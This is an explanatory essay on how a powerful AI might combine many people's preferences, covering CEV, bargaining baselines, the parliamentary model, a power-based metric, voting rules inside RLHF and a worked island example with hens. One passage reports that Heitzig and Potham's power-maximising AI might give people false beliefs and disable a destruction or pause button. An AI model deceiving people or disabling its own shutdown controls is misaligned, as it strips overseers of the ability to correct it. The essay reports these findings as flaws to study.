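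Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* gives the example of a small number of fanatics who sincerely believe that heretics deserve endless torture. They want this for its own sake and aren't making a threat, but some bargaining rules would give them as much power as a very effective threat would. Cederborg proposes giving the target a say. The AI would count a preference about a particular person, such as Steve, only if it reflects concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. The same rule would protect everyone in the group. Cederborg thinks any AI that does what a large group wants lacks this protection, because billions of other people will always outweigh Steve in deciding which preferences about him the AI adopts.

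Four cases show how this rule differs from the two older filters.

| Preference | Harsanyi | Dworkin | Cederborg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hens should not suffer | Counts | Excluded | Counts |
| A richer neighbour should lose money, from envy | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded unless the neighbour approves |
| An unwilling neighbour should pray, for the good of his soul | Counts | Excluded | Counts if praying for his soul's sake is concern for his well-being |
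| Ben's attacker should go to prison | Counts unless the motive is malice | Excluded | Unclear, since it is about both Ben and the attacker |

The rule lets through both concern for hens and a wish to hurt them, because hens aren't in the group it protects. A designer who wanted to block the wish to hurt them would have to add hens to the group and then decide what a hen would approve of.

The exception for well-being favours people who interfere out of kindness. Prude's wish to keep the book from Lewd might qualify as concern, in which case Lewd could not veto it. Lewd's wish to corrupt Prude, however, needs Prude's approval. Prude has good reason to refuse, because then nobody reads the book, which is his first choice (see the last column of the earlier table). An inquisitor who tortures heretics to save their souls might try to use the same exception. Cederborg expects any common-sense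 reading of the terms to exclude this, so the AI or its designers must supply that reading.

Approval can also prevent some conflicts with the Pareto principle. Suppose nine people would each pay 1 towards a prize for Steve if he sang badly in public, because each values laughing at him at 2. Steve values the prize at 9 and the humiliation at −4, so all ten favour the plan. If the AI ignores the wish to laugh, the others' loss of 9 outweighs Steve's gain of 5, and the AI rejects the plan. The plan passes if Steve approves of the preference, much as Prude waived his right under Gibbard's scheme. If he refuses on principle, the AI rejects a plan that everyone, including Steve, would have preferred.

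### The contributors' check and the fallback

Yudkowsky's filter tests the result of the whole procedure before it tests any single wish. In his Arbital entry, he describes what he calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose that 90% of humanity, even after the best possible extrapolation, would want a world in which they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them, and that they would enjoy this so much that the other 10% couldn't outweigh them, however strongly they objected. For example, if each of 90 people gains 2 and each of 10 objectors loses 15, the majority wins by 180 to 150. The people building the AI, who are among the objectors, would then have brought about something they find horrible.

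Yudkowsky proposes the following steps.

1. Extrapolate everyone on Earth as usual.
2. Extrapolate only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and let their combined volition accept or reject the first result as a whole. If it accepts, the AI carries out the result.
3. If it rejects, extrapolate everyone again, but leave out any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would neither bother to extrapolate other people's volitions nor care about their welfare.
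4. Let the contributors' volition accept or reject this fallback. If it rejects again, the AI shuts down safely and the builders think again or turn to a plan agreed beforehand.

The contributors can't amend anything, which limits how far they can shape the future to their own tastes. The AI also removes some strategic thoughts from the models. People in the first extrapolation don't worry about the check, so they can't tailor their wishes to pass it. The contributors judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow, so they don't consider whether the fallback might suit them better.

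That restriction can conflict with the Pareto principle. The contributors might find both results intolerable when judged alone, even though shutting down would leave everyone worse off than accepting one of the results. Preventing the contributors from making that comparison makes their verdict harder to manipulate, but it also keeps them from choosing the lesser evil.

Yudkowsky justifies the third step as poetic justice. A person the fallback leaves out can hardly complain that the builders acted unilaterally, since that part of him would have done the same. This argument is effective against a would-be tyrant, but less convincing for someone who would behave badly with unchecked power and will never have any. The experiments suggest there may be many such people, because players destroyed far more when they could hide it. The AI would also have to specify the imagined situation precisely,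 since the same person might pass when acting alone and fail when acting in a group.

The wording leaves open who counts as "other people". The 90% in the example might treat one another considerately and care nothing for the artificial people. If the test covers only their treatment of fellow humans, they all pass and the fallback gives the same result as before. If it also covers artificial people, it removes the wishes that caused the problem. If it covers hens as well, it might remove some of almost everyone's wishes.

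Another weakness is that the contributors protect artificial people only if enough contributors care about them, which the procedure does not guarantee. The contributors' weights might reflect what each person achieved, what others could reasonably have expected from them, or how much they did relative to what they could have done. By the first measure, a billionaire who gives a thousandth of his fortune could easily outweigh a clerk who gives her savings, while by the third, the clerk would outweigh him.

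## Choosing the rule and the baseline for disagreement

Filters and checks can keep some hostile preferences out of a procedure, but people will still disagree, so the designer needs a rule for settling the remaining conflicts. Many rules also need a baseline, the outcome the parties assume will follow if they fail to agree. The baseline can matter as much as the rule, because anyone who expects to do well without an agreement can hold out for better terms.

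### Majority rule with a powerful AI

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines that 51% of humanity agree about everything and would mildly like an AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Hurting the minority beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that wins a two-way vote against each of the others. An AI built to choose the Condorcet winner would have to do it, even if the majority barely cares. Adding lotteries to the options doesn't change the result, because the majority also prefers hurting the minority to any lottery.

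Similar voting rules do less damage in ordinary politics, where persecuting 49% of a country is risky and expensive. Cederborg points out that a majority that only slightly wants to persecute the minority would not vote for a civil war, and that elected officials face constitutional and informal checks. A powerful enough AI could remove both the risk and the expense. Adding utilities would protect the minority in this case. If 51 people each gain 1 from the persecution and 49 each lose 100, the total falls by 4,849. But the designer would then need to put everyone's utilities on a common scale, which raises all the difficulties of normalisation.

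Majority rule has a different problem when there is no united majority. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are dividing power over an AI, and each wants the largest possible share.

| Division | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Y, which Ben and Cleo prefer |
| Y | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Z, which Ada and Cleo prefer |
| Z | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | X, which Ada and Ben prefer |

Every other division can lose too. Any two of the three can take the third person's share and split it between themselves. If the third person has nothing, one of the two can offer that person a new split that gives them both more. Even an equal split loses to one that gives Ada and Ben half each. The result therefore depends on when the voting stops, and whoever holds power at a given point may be able to stop it then.

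Which division has the highest total utility depends on how each person's utility relates to their share of power. If utility equals the share, every division totals 1. If it equals the square root of the share, so that the first bit of power matters most, an equal split has the highest total, at 1.73. X and Z each total about 1.41, and Y totals 1.37.

### The parliamentary model

In 2009, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a method that gives small groups some influence even when another group has a majority. They designed it for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a post on LessWrong, reprints Bostrom's summary, in which the person imagines a parliament that works as follows.

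1. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the probability that the person assigns to it.
2. The delegates bargain, for example by trading support on one issue for support on another.
3. They bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.
4. The parliament actually adopts whichever option has the most votes.

Bostrom's example is someone who assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism. This person would live mostly for themselves but might give part of their income to research on threats to human survival. The utilitarian delegates care enough about that issue to give up their influence on other issues.

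The pretended lottery means that a majority can't count on winning. Suppose Cederborg's two groups value three outcomes like this.

| Outcome | Each person in the 51% | Each person in the 49% |
|---|---|---|
| The majority hurts the minority | 11 | −100 |
| The groups leave each other alone | 10 | 10 |
| The minority gets its favourite outcome | 0 | 11 |

If the majority were certain of victory, it would choose 11 over 10. If it believes a lottery will decide the vote, it expects only 0.51 × 11 + 0.49 × 0 = 5.61 without a deal. The minority expects 0.51 × (−100) + 0.49 × 11 = −45.61. Both groups prefer to leave each other alone, so everyone votes for that. Pretending also avoids the risk that a real lottery would pick an option hardly anyone supports.

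Arbital applies this model to CEV, with people in place of moral theories. Yudkowsky liked it because a minority that cares intensely about one thing, such as animals, could use most of its limited influence on that.

The method is incomplete because Bostrom left open who sets the agenda and didn't fully specify what forbidding blackmail would mean. The delegates also need something to trade. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines a single choice between A and B, where A is vastly worse than B under one theory but a tiny bit better under a slightly more probable one. With no other issues to trade and no compromise available, A wins. Other commenters suggest having the delegates bargain before they know which decisions will come up, or adding dummy bills that the delegates believe are real.

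Toby Newberry and Ord published a fuller account in 2021. According to *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, one version in that account holds separate votes on separate decisions, and its choices can form a cycle. Cederborg therefore analyses a single vote, in which people's delegates decide what AI to build next.

### The advantage of wanting to hurt people

The lottery that protects minorities also rewards anyone who sincerely wants to hurt others. A commenter on Cederborg's post suggests a case with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. Suppose the other four value cake at 1, being spanked at −4 and getting neither at 0. If the five reach no agreement, each of the four has an 80% chance of cake and a 20% chance of being spanked, for an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. They are therefore no better off failing to agree than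 agreeing to have neither.

Yudkowsky's version involves all of humanity. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad for the others as a good future is good. Without an agreement, the others expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. A future in which they get nothing is worth 0, which is slightly better. The hostile 1% can therefore demand that all resources go to their own projects in exchange for not doing harm, and the others would prefer this to no agreement.

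In general, if a share f of the population is hostile, the others would accept getting nothing once the harm is (1 − f)/f times as large as the benefit of the good future.

| Hostile share of the population | Harm at which the others would settle for nothing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 times as bad |
| 1% | 99 times |
| 0.1% | 999 times |
| One in a million | 999,999 times |

If the harm is worse than this, the others would accept an outcome that is worse than nothing. Cederborg's fanatics would give up a small chance of inflicting the greatest possible punishment on heretics in return for a near certainty of a lesser one, and the heretics would agree to avoid the risk of the greatest punishment. If the greatest punishment has a value of −10,000 and 1% of people are fanatics, the heretics' expected value without a deal is −99.01, so they would accept a certain punishment worth −99.

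A ban on blackmail doesn't solve this, because the fanatics aren't making a threat. Cederborg notes that the problem rarely matters when one person weighs moral theories, because few theories that anyone takes seriously favor an outcome for being bad by another theory's standards. It matters more when combining the preferences of different people, because many people want to hurt others.

In his 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepted the criticism as reason enough not to use a random dictator as the baseline. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot this flaw, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

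### Changing the baseline

The simplest fix is to tell the delegates that the option with the most votes will win. A tiny group could then no longer extract concessions this way, but a united 51% could again do whatever it liked to everyone else.

Cederborg also considers keeping the lottery but letting delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, meaning options that make nobody worse off. This would exclude the hell. He objects that in a group of billions, anything the AI does, including nothing, makes somebody worse off, so delegates would have no options to vote on. Whether he is right depends on the baseline. Inaction makes some people worse off than they are now, because they will fall ill and die. But if the baseline is what would happen if the AI did nothing, inaction makes nobody worse off by definition. Inaction then remains an option, but it may be the only one, because one person's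 opposition is enough to rule out any change.

#### Nash bargaining

The Nash bargaining solution chooses the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the baseline. If Ada multiplies her utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times as large and their ranking stays the same. The rule therefore needs cardinal utilities but no common scale. When the three neighbours divide power and the baseline is that each has none, an equal split has the largest product, 1/27. X, Y and Z all have a product of zero, because each leaves someone with nothing.

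Other bargaining rules can give different results from the same baseline. Suppose Ada and Ben each like the other's favourite least. Ada finds a compromise 90% as good as her favourite, while Ben finds it only 40% as good as his. If they bargain from their worst options, Nash's rule gives the compromise a 5/6 chance and Ben's favourite a 1/6 chance. Ada then gets 75% of her greatest possible gain and Ben gets 50% of his. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule equalises these percentages by giving the compromise a 2/3 chance, so both get 60%. A commenter on the LessWrong post uses this result to show how cardinal information can shape a compromise.

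Nash's rule also shows how much the baseline matters when a minority is hostile. In an example with 100 people, one person values a hell for the others at 1, having all resources for harmless projects at 0.5, and the others' ideal world at 0. The other 99 agree on how to use resources, and they value having all of them at 1 and none at 0. The table compares a random-dictator baseline with one in which the AI does nothing, an outcome everyone values at 0.

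| Value of the hell to the 99 | What they expect from a random dictator | Hostile person's share, random dictator | Hostile person's share, no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.89 | 2.1% | 1% |
| −100 | −0.01 | 3.0% | 1% |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | 12.0% | 1% |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | 100% | 1% |

Yudkowsky's figure of −0.01 is therefore the most the others would concede, and they need not concede that much. A hostile person who could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer might get everything, but Nash's rule gives them only 3%, though this share still grows with the harm they want to do. With a no-action baseline, the share stays at 1% however bad the hell is, because the others would never agree to it and nobody can impose it on them.

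The no-action baseline also has drawbacks. It favours whoever benefits from the way things are now. Suppose a farmer values keeping hens in cages at 10 and keeping them in a barn at 8, while the hens' welfare is −10 in cages and 10 in the barn. If the hens stay in cages unless there is an agreement, the farmer can refuse the barn until somebody pays him, which the hens cannot do. A single person who would lose from every possible change could also block all of them. The designer also has to define inaction. If an idle AI would leave its builders' rivals free to build another, "no action" might mean a world run by the rivals.

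#### Using the random dictator as a benchmark

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has proposed a procedure that uses the random dictator as a benchmark for approval rather than for bargaining. It is meant for decisions with vast consequences, such as whether to colonise space, which could affect future beings very unlike humans. The people making the decision try to imagine which option each affected being would want them to choose. They then imagine a lottery that picks one of these beings at random, taking moral weights into account, and carries out its favourite option. A being counts as approving of an option if it would prefer that option to the lottery. The option with the most weighted approval wins.

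This requires much less information than adding utilities. The decision-makers need to guess which option a being would like most and which others it would prefer to the lottery, but not how much it would gain. They make their guesses independently, and the procedure gives more weight to guesses that are more precise and less dependent on other people's.

The benchmark handles the united 51% well. Both groups prefer leaving each other alone to the lottery, so that option has 100% approval, while the majority's plan has only 51%. The benchmark does less well with the hostile 1%. If the hell has a value of −100, the 99 other people value the lottery at −0.01 and getting nothing at 0, so they prefer getting nothing. The hostile person values the lottery at 0.01 and having all the resources at 0.5. Giving that person everything therefore has unanimous approval. So does a split of 97% to 3%, and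 counting approvals can't distinguish between the two.

Heitzig also describes a variant that measures how far each option lies between the lottery and a being's favourite. In this example, that variant would favour the 99 until the hell became almost 20,000 times as bad as the good future is good.

### Replies to Cederborg

One reply is that utilities are bounded. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone, a terrible punishment may already be close to it, and the heretics would have little reason to accept that punishment just to avoid a small chance of something worse. Cederborg thinks a clever enough AI could always devise something far worse than the lesser punishment. The strength of the reply depends on where the limit lies. If the worst outcome is only as bad as the best is good, a hostile 1% reduces what the others expect from 1 to 0.98, so they would concede very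 little. A limit of −100 would still be enough for Yudkowsky's example.

A commenter on Cederborg's post tentatively suggests that threats to hurt future minds might have less power if those minds were designed for well-being. Evolution may have made the worst human suffering much more intense than the greatest happiness, but designed minds might have a more even range.

The same commenter guesses that nobody would still want eternal torture for others after proper extrapolation, because people who advocate it are confused, and adds that true fanatics are rare. Cederborg answers that the problem does not depend on religion, and that sadists could take the fanatics' place. Whatever group the procedure covers, it gives the most extra influence to those with the strongest and most stable determination to hurt others.

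Both sides make predictions that nobody can yet test. In the money-destruction experiments, about one person in ten destroyed money when they had nothing to fear, but the harm was small and the players hadn't undergone anything like extrapolation. Extrapolation could make the flaw harmless without removing every hostile wish. If one person in a million remained hostile, the others would concede everything only if the harm were about a million times as bad as the good future is good. A designer who relies on this needs to know how many hostile people would remain and how bad an outcome a superintelligent AI could produce.

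The designer could also exclude fanatics by name. The commenter thinks this might be acceptable because fanatics are so unpopular, but warns that exclusions make it harder to agree on what an AI should do and could even lead to war.

Cederborg thinks removing the fanatics would leave a deeper problem. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants an AI to make him stop liking it. They all feel equally strongly, and nobody has any view about personal autonomy. None of them is a fanatic, but an AI that does what the group wants will change Dave. The others outweigh him, just as they outweighed Steve, both under majority rule and in a sum with equal weights. Bargaining from a no-action baseline would give Dave a veto, though Cederborg would presumably say that the AI was then no longer doing what the group wanted.

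Another commenter doubts that anyone would accept a baseline chosen by designers. Parties compare any deal with what they could get without one, and strong parties might get a lot by force. A state that could eliminate its opponents and then negotiate with whoever was left would accept a procedure only if it offered something better. Cederborg agrees that governments are unlikely to adopt the parliamentary version of CEV now that its flaw is known. But the objection applies equally to a no-action baseline, which assumes that nobody will use force if the talks fail.

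### Combining people's power

All these rules let people gain influence by wanting something strongly or wanting something terrible. Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that an AI should ignore what people want and instead increase their power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals.

The AI starts with a list of goals that a person might have, each a set of outcomes. For each goal, it estimates the probability V that the person would achieve it if they tried, given what they know, how well they choose and how others are likely to behave. It then squares these probabilities, which makes reliable control count for more than unreliable control, and adds up the squares to get X. The person's power in bits is log₂X. The exponent can be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham use 2 in their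 experiment.

| Situation | X | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Can bring about any one of 8 outcomes | 8 | 3 |
| Can bring about either of 2 outcomes | 2 | 1 |
| Can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all | 4 × 0.5² = 1 | 0 |
| Has no control over which of 10 equally likely outcomes occurs | 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 | −3.3 |

To combine people's power at a given moment, the AI adds up 1/X for everyone and tries to minimize the total. Suppose Ada and Ben can each bring about either of two outcomes, so X is 2 for each of them and the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If Ada loses one of her options, her term rises to 1, and the total stays above 1 however many options Ben gains. The AI therefore can't justify taking away someone's last choice by giving more options to someone who already has at least two. Further adjustments discourage it from sacrificing people's present power for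 their future power, or the reverse.

A fanatic gets no extra influence under this scheme, because the AI doesn't measure how much he wants to punish heretics. A utility monster gets none either, since no probability can exceed 1. But people with urgent needs also get no extra influence. If Cleo depends on a medicine, losing access to it may count no more than losing a trivial option.

The designer also has to choose the list of possible goals, which brings back the problem of scale. Heitzig and Potham apply their measure only to humans. If a designer added a cow with no control over which of ten equally likely outcomes occurred, her term would be 10, as much as the combined terms of twenty people with two options each. If the designer divided the same possibilities into 1,000 equally likely outcomes, her term would be 1,000.

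The scheme treats people differently according to how well they choose. Offering more options increases someone's power only until the choice becomes confusing. In Heitzig and Potham's model, with its exponent set to 2, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person picks the option that suits their goal. Someone with a β of 2 should get about 6 options, and someone with a β of 3 about 19. The AI would also ask people to confirm commands, especially irreversible ones, because this reduces mistakes.

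Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid with one robot and one human behind a locked door. The robot didn't know which square the human wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that an AI can learn to be helpful without knowing a person's goal. But the grid had only one human, so the experiment didn't test the rule for combining different people's power.

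Heitzig and Potham also analysed other situations and found behaviour that people might not want. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more of their possible goals. It would often disable a button that could destroy it, since a destroyed AI can't help anyone, and might disable a pause button if it considered itself very helpful. They call for independent experts to look for flaws in the whole approach.

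### The rule inside language models

Developers who train language models on many people's ratings may never explicitly choose a rule for combining them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of responses to a prompt. Developers train a reward model whose scores predict these choices, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The usual method assumes that all raters share one standard, apart from random errors. This training can amount to a Borda count. Conitzer and colleagues credit this result to 2023 work by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

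This is because the reward model is trained only on pooled comparisons. If raters disagree, a response scores well when it tends to beat the others, and its average win rate matches its Borda score when raters compare every pair equally often. Adding a near-copy of a response can therefore change the result. Suppose 60 raters prefer response A to response B and 40 prefer B to A. The developers then add B*, which is almost the same as B but which everyone likes slightly less.

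| Response | Against A | Against B | Against B* | Average rate of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
| B* | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest score, although most raters still prefer A. This violates independence of clones, the condition that near-copies shouldn't affect the result in this way. Conitzer and colleagues consider this condition especially important for chatbots, which can easily produce many similar responses.

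They propose making the rule explicit. In one version, several raters rank the same responses, and developers use a chosen voting rule to combine the rankings before training the reward model. A rule that picks the majority winner would choose A here, with or without B*. In another version, developers train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, then simulate a representative sample of the population and combine the predicted ratings. This could correct for an unrepresentative set of raters, but it depends on how accurately the model predicts the views of people who gave no feedback.

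A simulated vote could also choose the response directly, either to produce training examples or each time someone uses the chatbot. On a controversial question, the rule could pick several responses that represent different groups and combine them into one answer.

The choice of rule also affects whether raters have a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10, while two others give it 6. If all three answer honestly, the average is 5, but the first rater can lower it to 4, closer to their own view, by giving the response 0. The median is 6 either way. The median discards some information about how strongly people feel, but it gives raters less incentive to lie.

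Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether all raters should have equal weight. They also suggest that groups with very different views could have separate AI systems, just as diners who can't agree on a restaurant can split up. But a government may need one system for everybody, and separate systems might conflict.

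## A small society worked through under different choices

Ana, Ben and Cal live on an island with ten hens. They have three options. Under F, hen farming continues. Under G, it ends and the hens live out their lives in a sanctuary. Under R, Cal rules Ana and Ben, and farming continues. Each being's preferences are range-normalised, so its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1.

| | F | G | R |
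|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cal | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Each of ten hens | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum, humans only | **2.1** | 1.5 | 1 |

These figures are invented. They show how sensitive the result is to each choice a designer makes, not which result is right.

### Standing and a hen's weight

If only the humans have standing, farming continues unless Cal, who wishes to rule, has far more weight than the others. If his weight is c, farming (F) scores 1.6 + 0.5c and his rule (R) scores c, so R overtakes F only when c is above 3.2.

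If the hens have standing too, and each has weight w, G scores 1.5 + 10w while F stays at 2.1. G wins once w exceeds 0.06, that is, once a hen's whole range counts for more than 6% of a human's. The size of the flock matters just as much, because the threshold is 0.6 divided by the number of hens.

Published weights for chickens fall on both sides of 0.06. *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions* (Dusel and Wieck, 2025) collects several that economists and philosophers have proposed.

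| Basis for the weight | Weight | Winner with ten hens | Smallest flock for which G wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons, lowest of three versions | 0.000003 | F | about 197,000 |
| All neurons, highest of three versions | 0.017 | F | 36 |
| Cortical neurons | 0.0035 | F | 172 |
| Rethink Priorities, 5th percentile | 0.002 | F | 301 |
| Rethink Priorities, median | 0.332 | G | 2 |

The three versions in the first two rows differ in how they assume welfare depends on the number of neurons.

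Asking the public doesn't settle the weight either. Dusel and Wieck report an American survey of 651 people in which the suffering of one human equalled that of 8,489 to 14,310 farm animals, depending on the group of respondents. At those rates, G would need a flock of roughly 5,100 to 8,600 hens to win. In a Swedish survey of 1,072 people, however, 49.3% said that animal suffering should count equally with human suffering, and with equal weights G would win easily. Some respondents may also have been judging how much animals matter, and others how much animals feel.

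A designer who is unsure of the weight might take an average, but the two averages from the two-envelopes problem give opposite results. The average in human units is 0.505, so G wins by 6.55 to 2.1, while the average in hen units is about 0.02, so F wins by 2.1 to 1.7. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* argues for human units, and a designer who accepts that argument would choose G, which ends farming.

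### What the hens' scores assume

The hens' scores of 0 and 1 mean only that they are better off in the sanctuary than on the farm. If G instead meant that no more hens would hatch, the designer would have to compare a farmed life with no life at all. Someone who thinks a farmed life is worth living might then score F at 1 for the hens and G at 0. F would then win at every weight, and its lead would grow as the hens were given more weight.

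The same assumption matters in estimates for the real world. Kuruc and McFadden (2021) added animals' welfare to a model of the climate and the economy and found that animal farming imposes large costs on others. Most of these costs come from the animals' welfare, because the model assumes that their lives are worse than not existing. They call this assumption untestable and perhaps controversial, but find that the result holds over a wide range of views about how much worse those lives are.

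Dusel and Wieck converted several published estimates to euros per kilogram of meat. In one pair of estimates, the harm to organic chickens is €60 or €1 per kilogram, depending on how bad a chicken's life has to be before it stops being worth living. For conventional chickens, estimates from different studies range from €17 to €4,107.

If Ana prefers G out of concern for the hens, economists disagree about whether to count that concern. Some would leave it out once the hens have standing, because including it would count the hens' interests twice. Others would keep it because it is part of Ana's own welfare. If Ana would otherwise be indifferent between F and G, leaving it out raises the threshold from 0.06 to 0.1. With a weight of 0.08, the hens would get their sanctuary only if the procedure also counted Ana's concern for them.

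### Changing the humans' influence

The next table shows each person's pull towards farming, which is their score for F minus their score for G, multiplied by their weight. A negative figure favours ending farming. One hen with a weight of 1 would have a pull of −1. Dividing the humans' total by ten gives the threshold for a hen's weight.

| Choice | Ana | Ben | Cal | Total | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
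| Range normalisation, equal weights | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Variance normalisation | −0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Ben's weight halved | −0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| Cal's score for R set to 0, his others rescaled | −0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| R removed for everyone, all scores rescaled | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Three copies of Ana, a full vote each | −1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | G wins without the hens |

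Variance normalisation slightly reduces the hens' influence here because it divides their scores by a larger standard deviation, 0.47 against 0.41 for each human. The difference arises because every human scores one option between best and worst, while the hens have no middle option. But replacing F with ten versions of farming that differ only in the brand of feed lowers the threshold from 0.070 to 0.061, although nobody's view of farming has changed.

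#### Ben's knowledge

Suppose Ben does badly on a test about farming and the designer halves his weight. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) studies weights of this kind, which treat test performance as a sign of reliability but limit how much influence anyone can have. On the island, lowering Ben's weight cannot end farming unless the hens' preferences also count. Even if his weight fell to zero, the threshold would still be 0.01.

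As with Fred and the boxes, a lower weight doesn't correct any mistake Ben has made. If he overestimates how much the islanders need eggs, and would swap his scores for F and G if he knew the truth, then G would win by 2 to 1.6 without counting the hens. If the facts would leave his scores unchanged, the threshold should stay at 0.06. Discounting Ben's weight gives a threshold of 0.035 in either case, which is wrong both times.

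#### Cal's wish to rule

Setting Cal's score for R to 0 filters out his wish to rule, but it changes the threshold only if his scores are then rescaled, because the filter itself leaves his scores for F and G unchanged. His highest remaining score is 0.5, for farming, and stretching his scores to run from 0 to 1 again doubles it. The hens then need almost twice as much weight to overcome his preference for farming.

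If the designer left Cal's other scores as they were, Cal's range would be half as wide as everyone else's, and he could fairly complain that he had lost half his say as well as his wish to rule. Removing R for everybody avoids treating Cal differently, but with only two options left, the sum becomes a majority vote, and the threshold is 0.1.

#### Ana's copies

If Ana becomes three copies with a full vote each, G wins by 3.5 to 3.3 even without the hens. With two copies, F wins among the humans by 2.7 to 2.5, but G wins overall if each hen has a weight above 0.02. If all the copies share one vote, that threshold returns to 0.06.

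### Changing the rule

All these results come from adding up scores. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) studies how to combine people's rules for making repeated decisions. It notes that earlier work mostly defaults to an average with little attention to that choice, and it looks instead for a method that, over many decisions, serves each type of voter in proportion to its numbers. If the islanders faced the same choice every year and added up only the humans' scores, farming would win every year and Ana would never get her first choice.

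In a majority vote among the humans, F beats G with Ben's and Cal's votes and beats R with Ana's and Ben's. If each hen has a vote of weight w, G beats F if 1 + 10w exceeds 2, so the threshold for w is 0.1 instead of 0.06. Voting ignores that Ana minds farming less than Ben and Cal mind ending it, but it also ignores how much the hens have at stake.

The result of Nash bargaining depends on the baseline. If farming continues unless the humans agree to end it, Ben already has his best option and can refuse any change. If Cal rules unless they agree otherwise, he can refuse and stay in power. If failing to agree is worth 0 to everyone, the product of the humans' gains is 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.3 under F, and 0 under G and R because each leaves somebody with nothing. The humans choose F, and no lottery between the options gives a higher product.

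Suppose each hen joins the bargaining as a full party, represented by someone who knows what she wants, with the baseline still worth 0 to all. Farming leaves the hens with nothing and ending it leaves Cal with nothing, so only a lottery can benefit everyone. The product is highest with a 12/13 chance of G and a 1/13 chance of R. This gives Cal about an 8% chance of ruling the island, which a designer who added the hens to protect them might not expect. He gets it because a chance of R compensates him for G more efficiently than a chance of farming would.

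### Checks for a reviewer

Anyone reviewing a real proposal can start by changing one choice at a time: who has standing, how the procedure sets the scale, what weights and filters it uses, which rule combines the preferences, and what happens if there is no agreement. Dusel and Wieck recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis for policies that affect animals. Espinosa and Treich do something similar in *The Animal-Welfare Levy*. They derive a formula for a meat tax, examine how it changes under different economic and ethical assumptions, and then calculate the tax for chickens, pigs and cows.

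The reviewer also needs to check the list of options, because an option that nobody chooses can still change the result, as the paddock did. If someone proposes banishing Ana, and she scores that option at −1 while everyone else's range stays the same, the threshold rises to 0.08.

The next step is to find where the result flips. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to assessing public spending, calls this point a switching value and says officials should calculate it for at least their preferred option. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) uses an imaginary project that costs £2,000,000 to set up and has a net benefit of £582,000. Setting the net benefit to zero and solving for the set-up cost gives a switching value of £2,582,000. Similarly, setting F equal to G and solving for w gives the hens' threshold.

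A switching value is useful only when compared with a range of plausible values. In the Treasury's example, a 40% rise in equipment costs still leaves a net benefit of £432,000, so an official who thinks 40% is the worst case need not worry much about those costs. The hens' threshold of 0.06 is well inside Rethink Priorities' range for chickens, so a confident recommendation either way would be misleading. The Treasury also requires officials who give more weight to poorer households' gains to show the unweighted results next to the weighted ones. A reviewer of the island's procedure could likewise ask for the humans-only totals next to the totals with hens.

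Changing one choice at a time can miss the effects of combinations. Without the hens, two copies of Ana are not enough to end farming, and neither is halving Ben's weight. The two changes together are enough, because G then scores 2.25 and F scores 2.2.

Finally, the reviewer should work out who gains influence from each rule, since the stated weights can be a poor guide. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, 2013) compared the stated importance of the components of five indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, with their actual effect on the scores. The two often differed greatly. Correlations between the components often meant that no set of non-negative weights could produce the importance the developers had claimed. The hens are an extreme case of correlation because all ten want the same thing. Each hen has a weight of only 0.06, but together they have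 a weight of 0.6, which is more than Ben's or Cal's.

People can also gain influence by lying. If Ana claims that farming is as bad for her as living under Cal's rule, her score for F drops to 0. F and G then tie at 1.5 among the humans, and any positive weight for the hens is enough to end farming. If only Ben exaggerates, by scoring G at 0, the threshold rises to 0.11. Whoever reports the hens' preferences can exaggerate them too.
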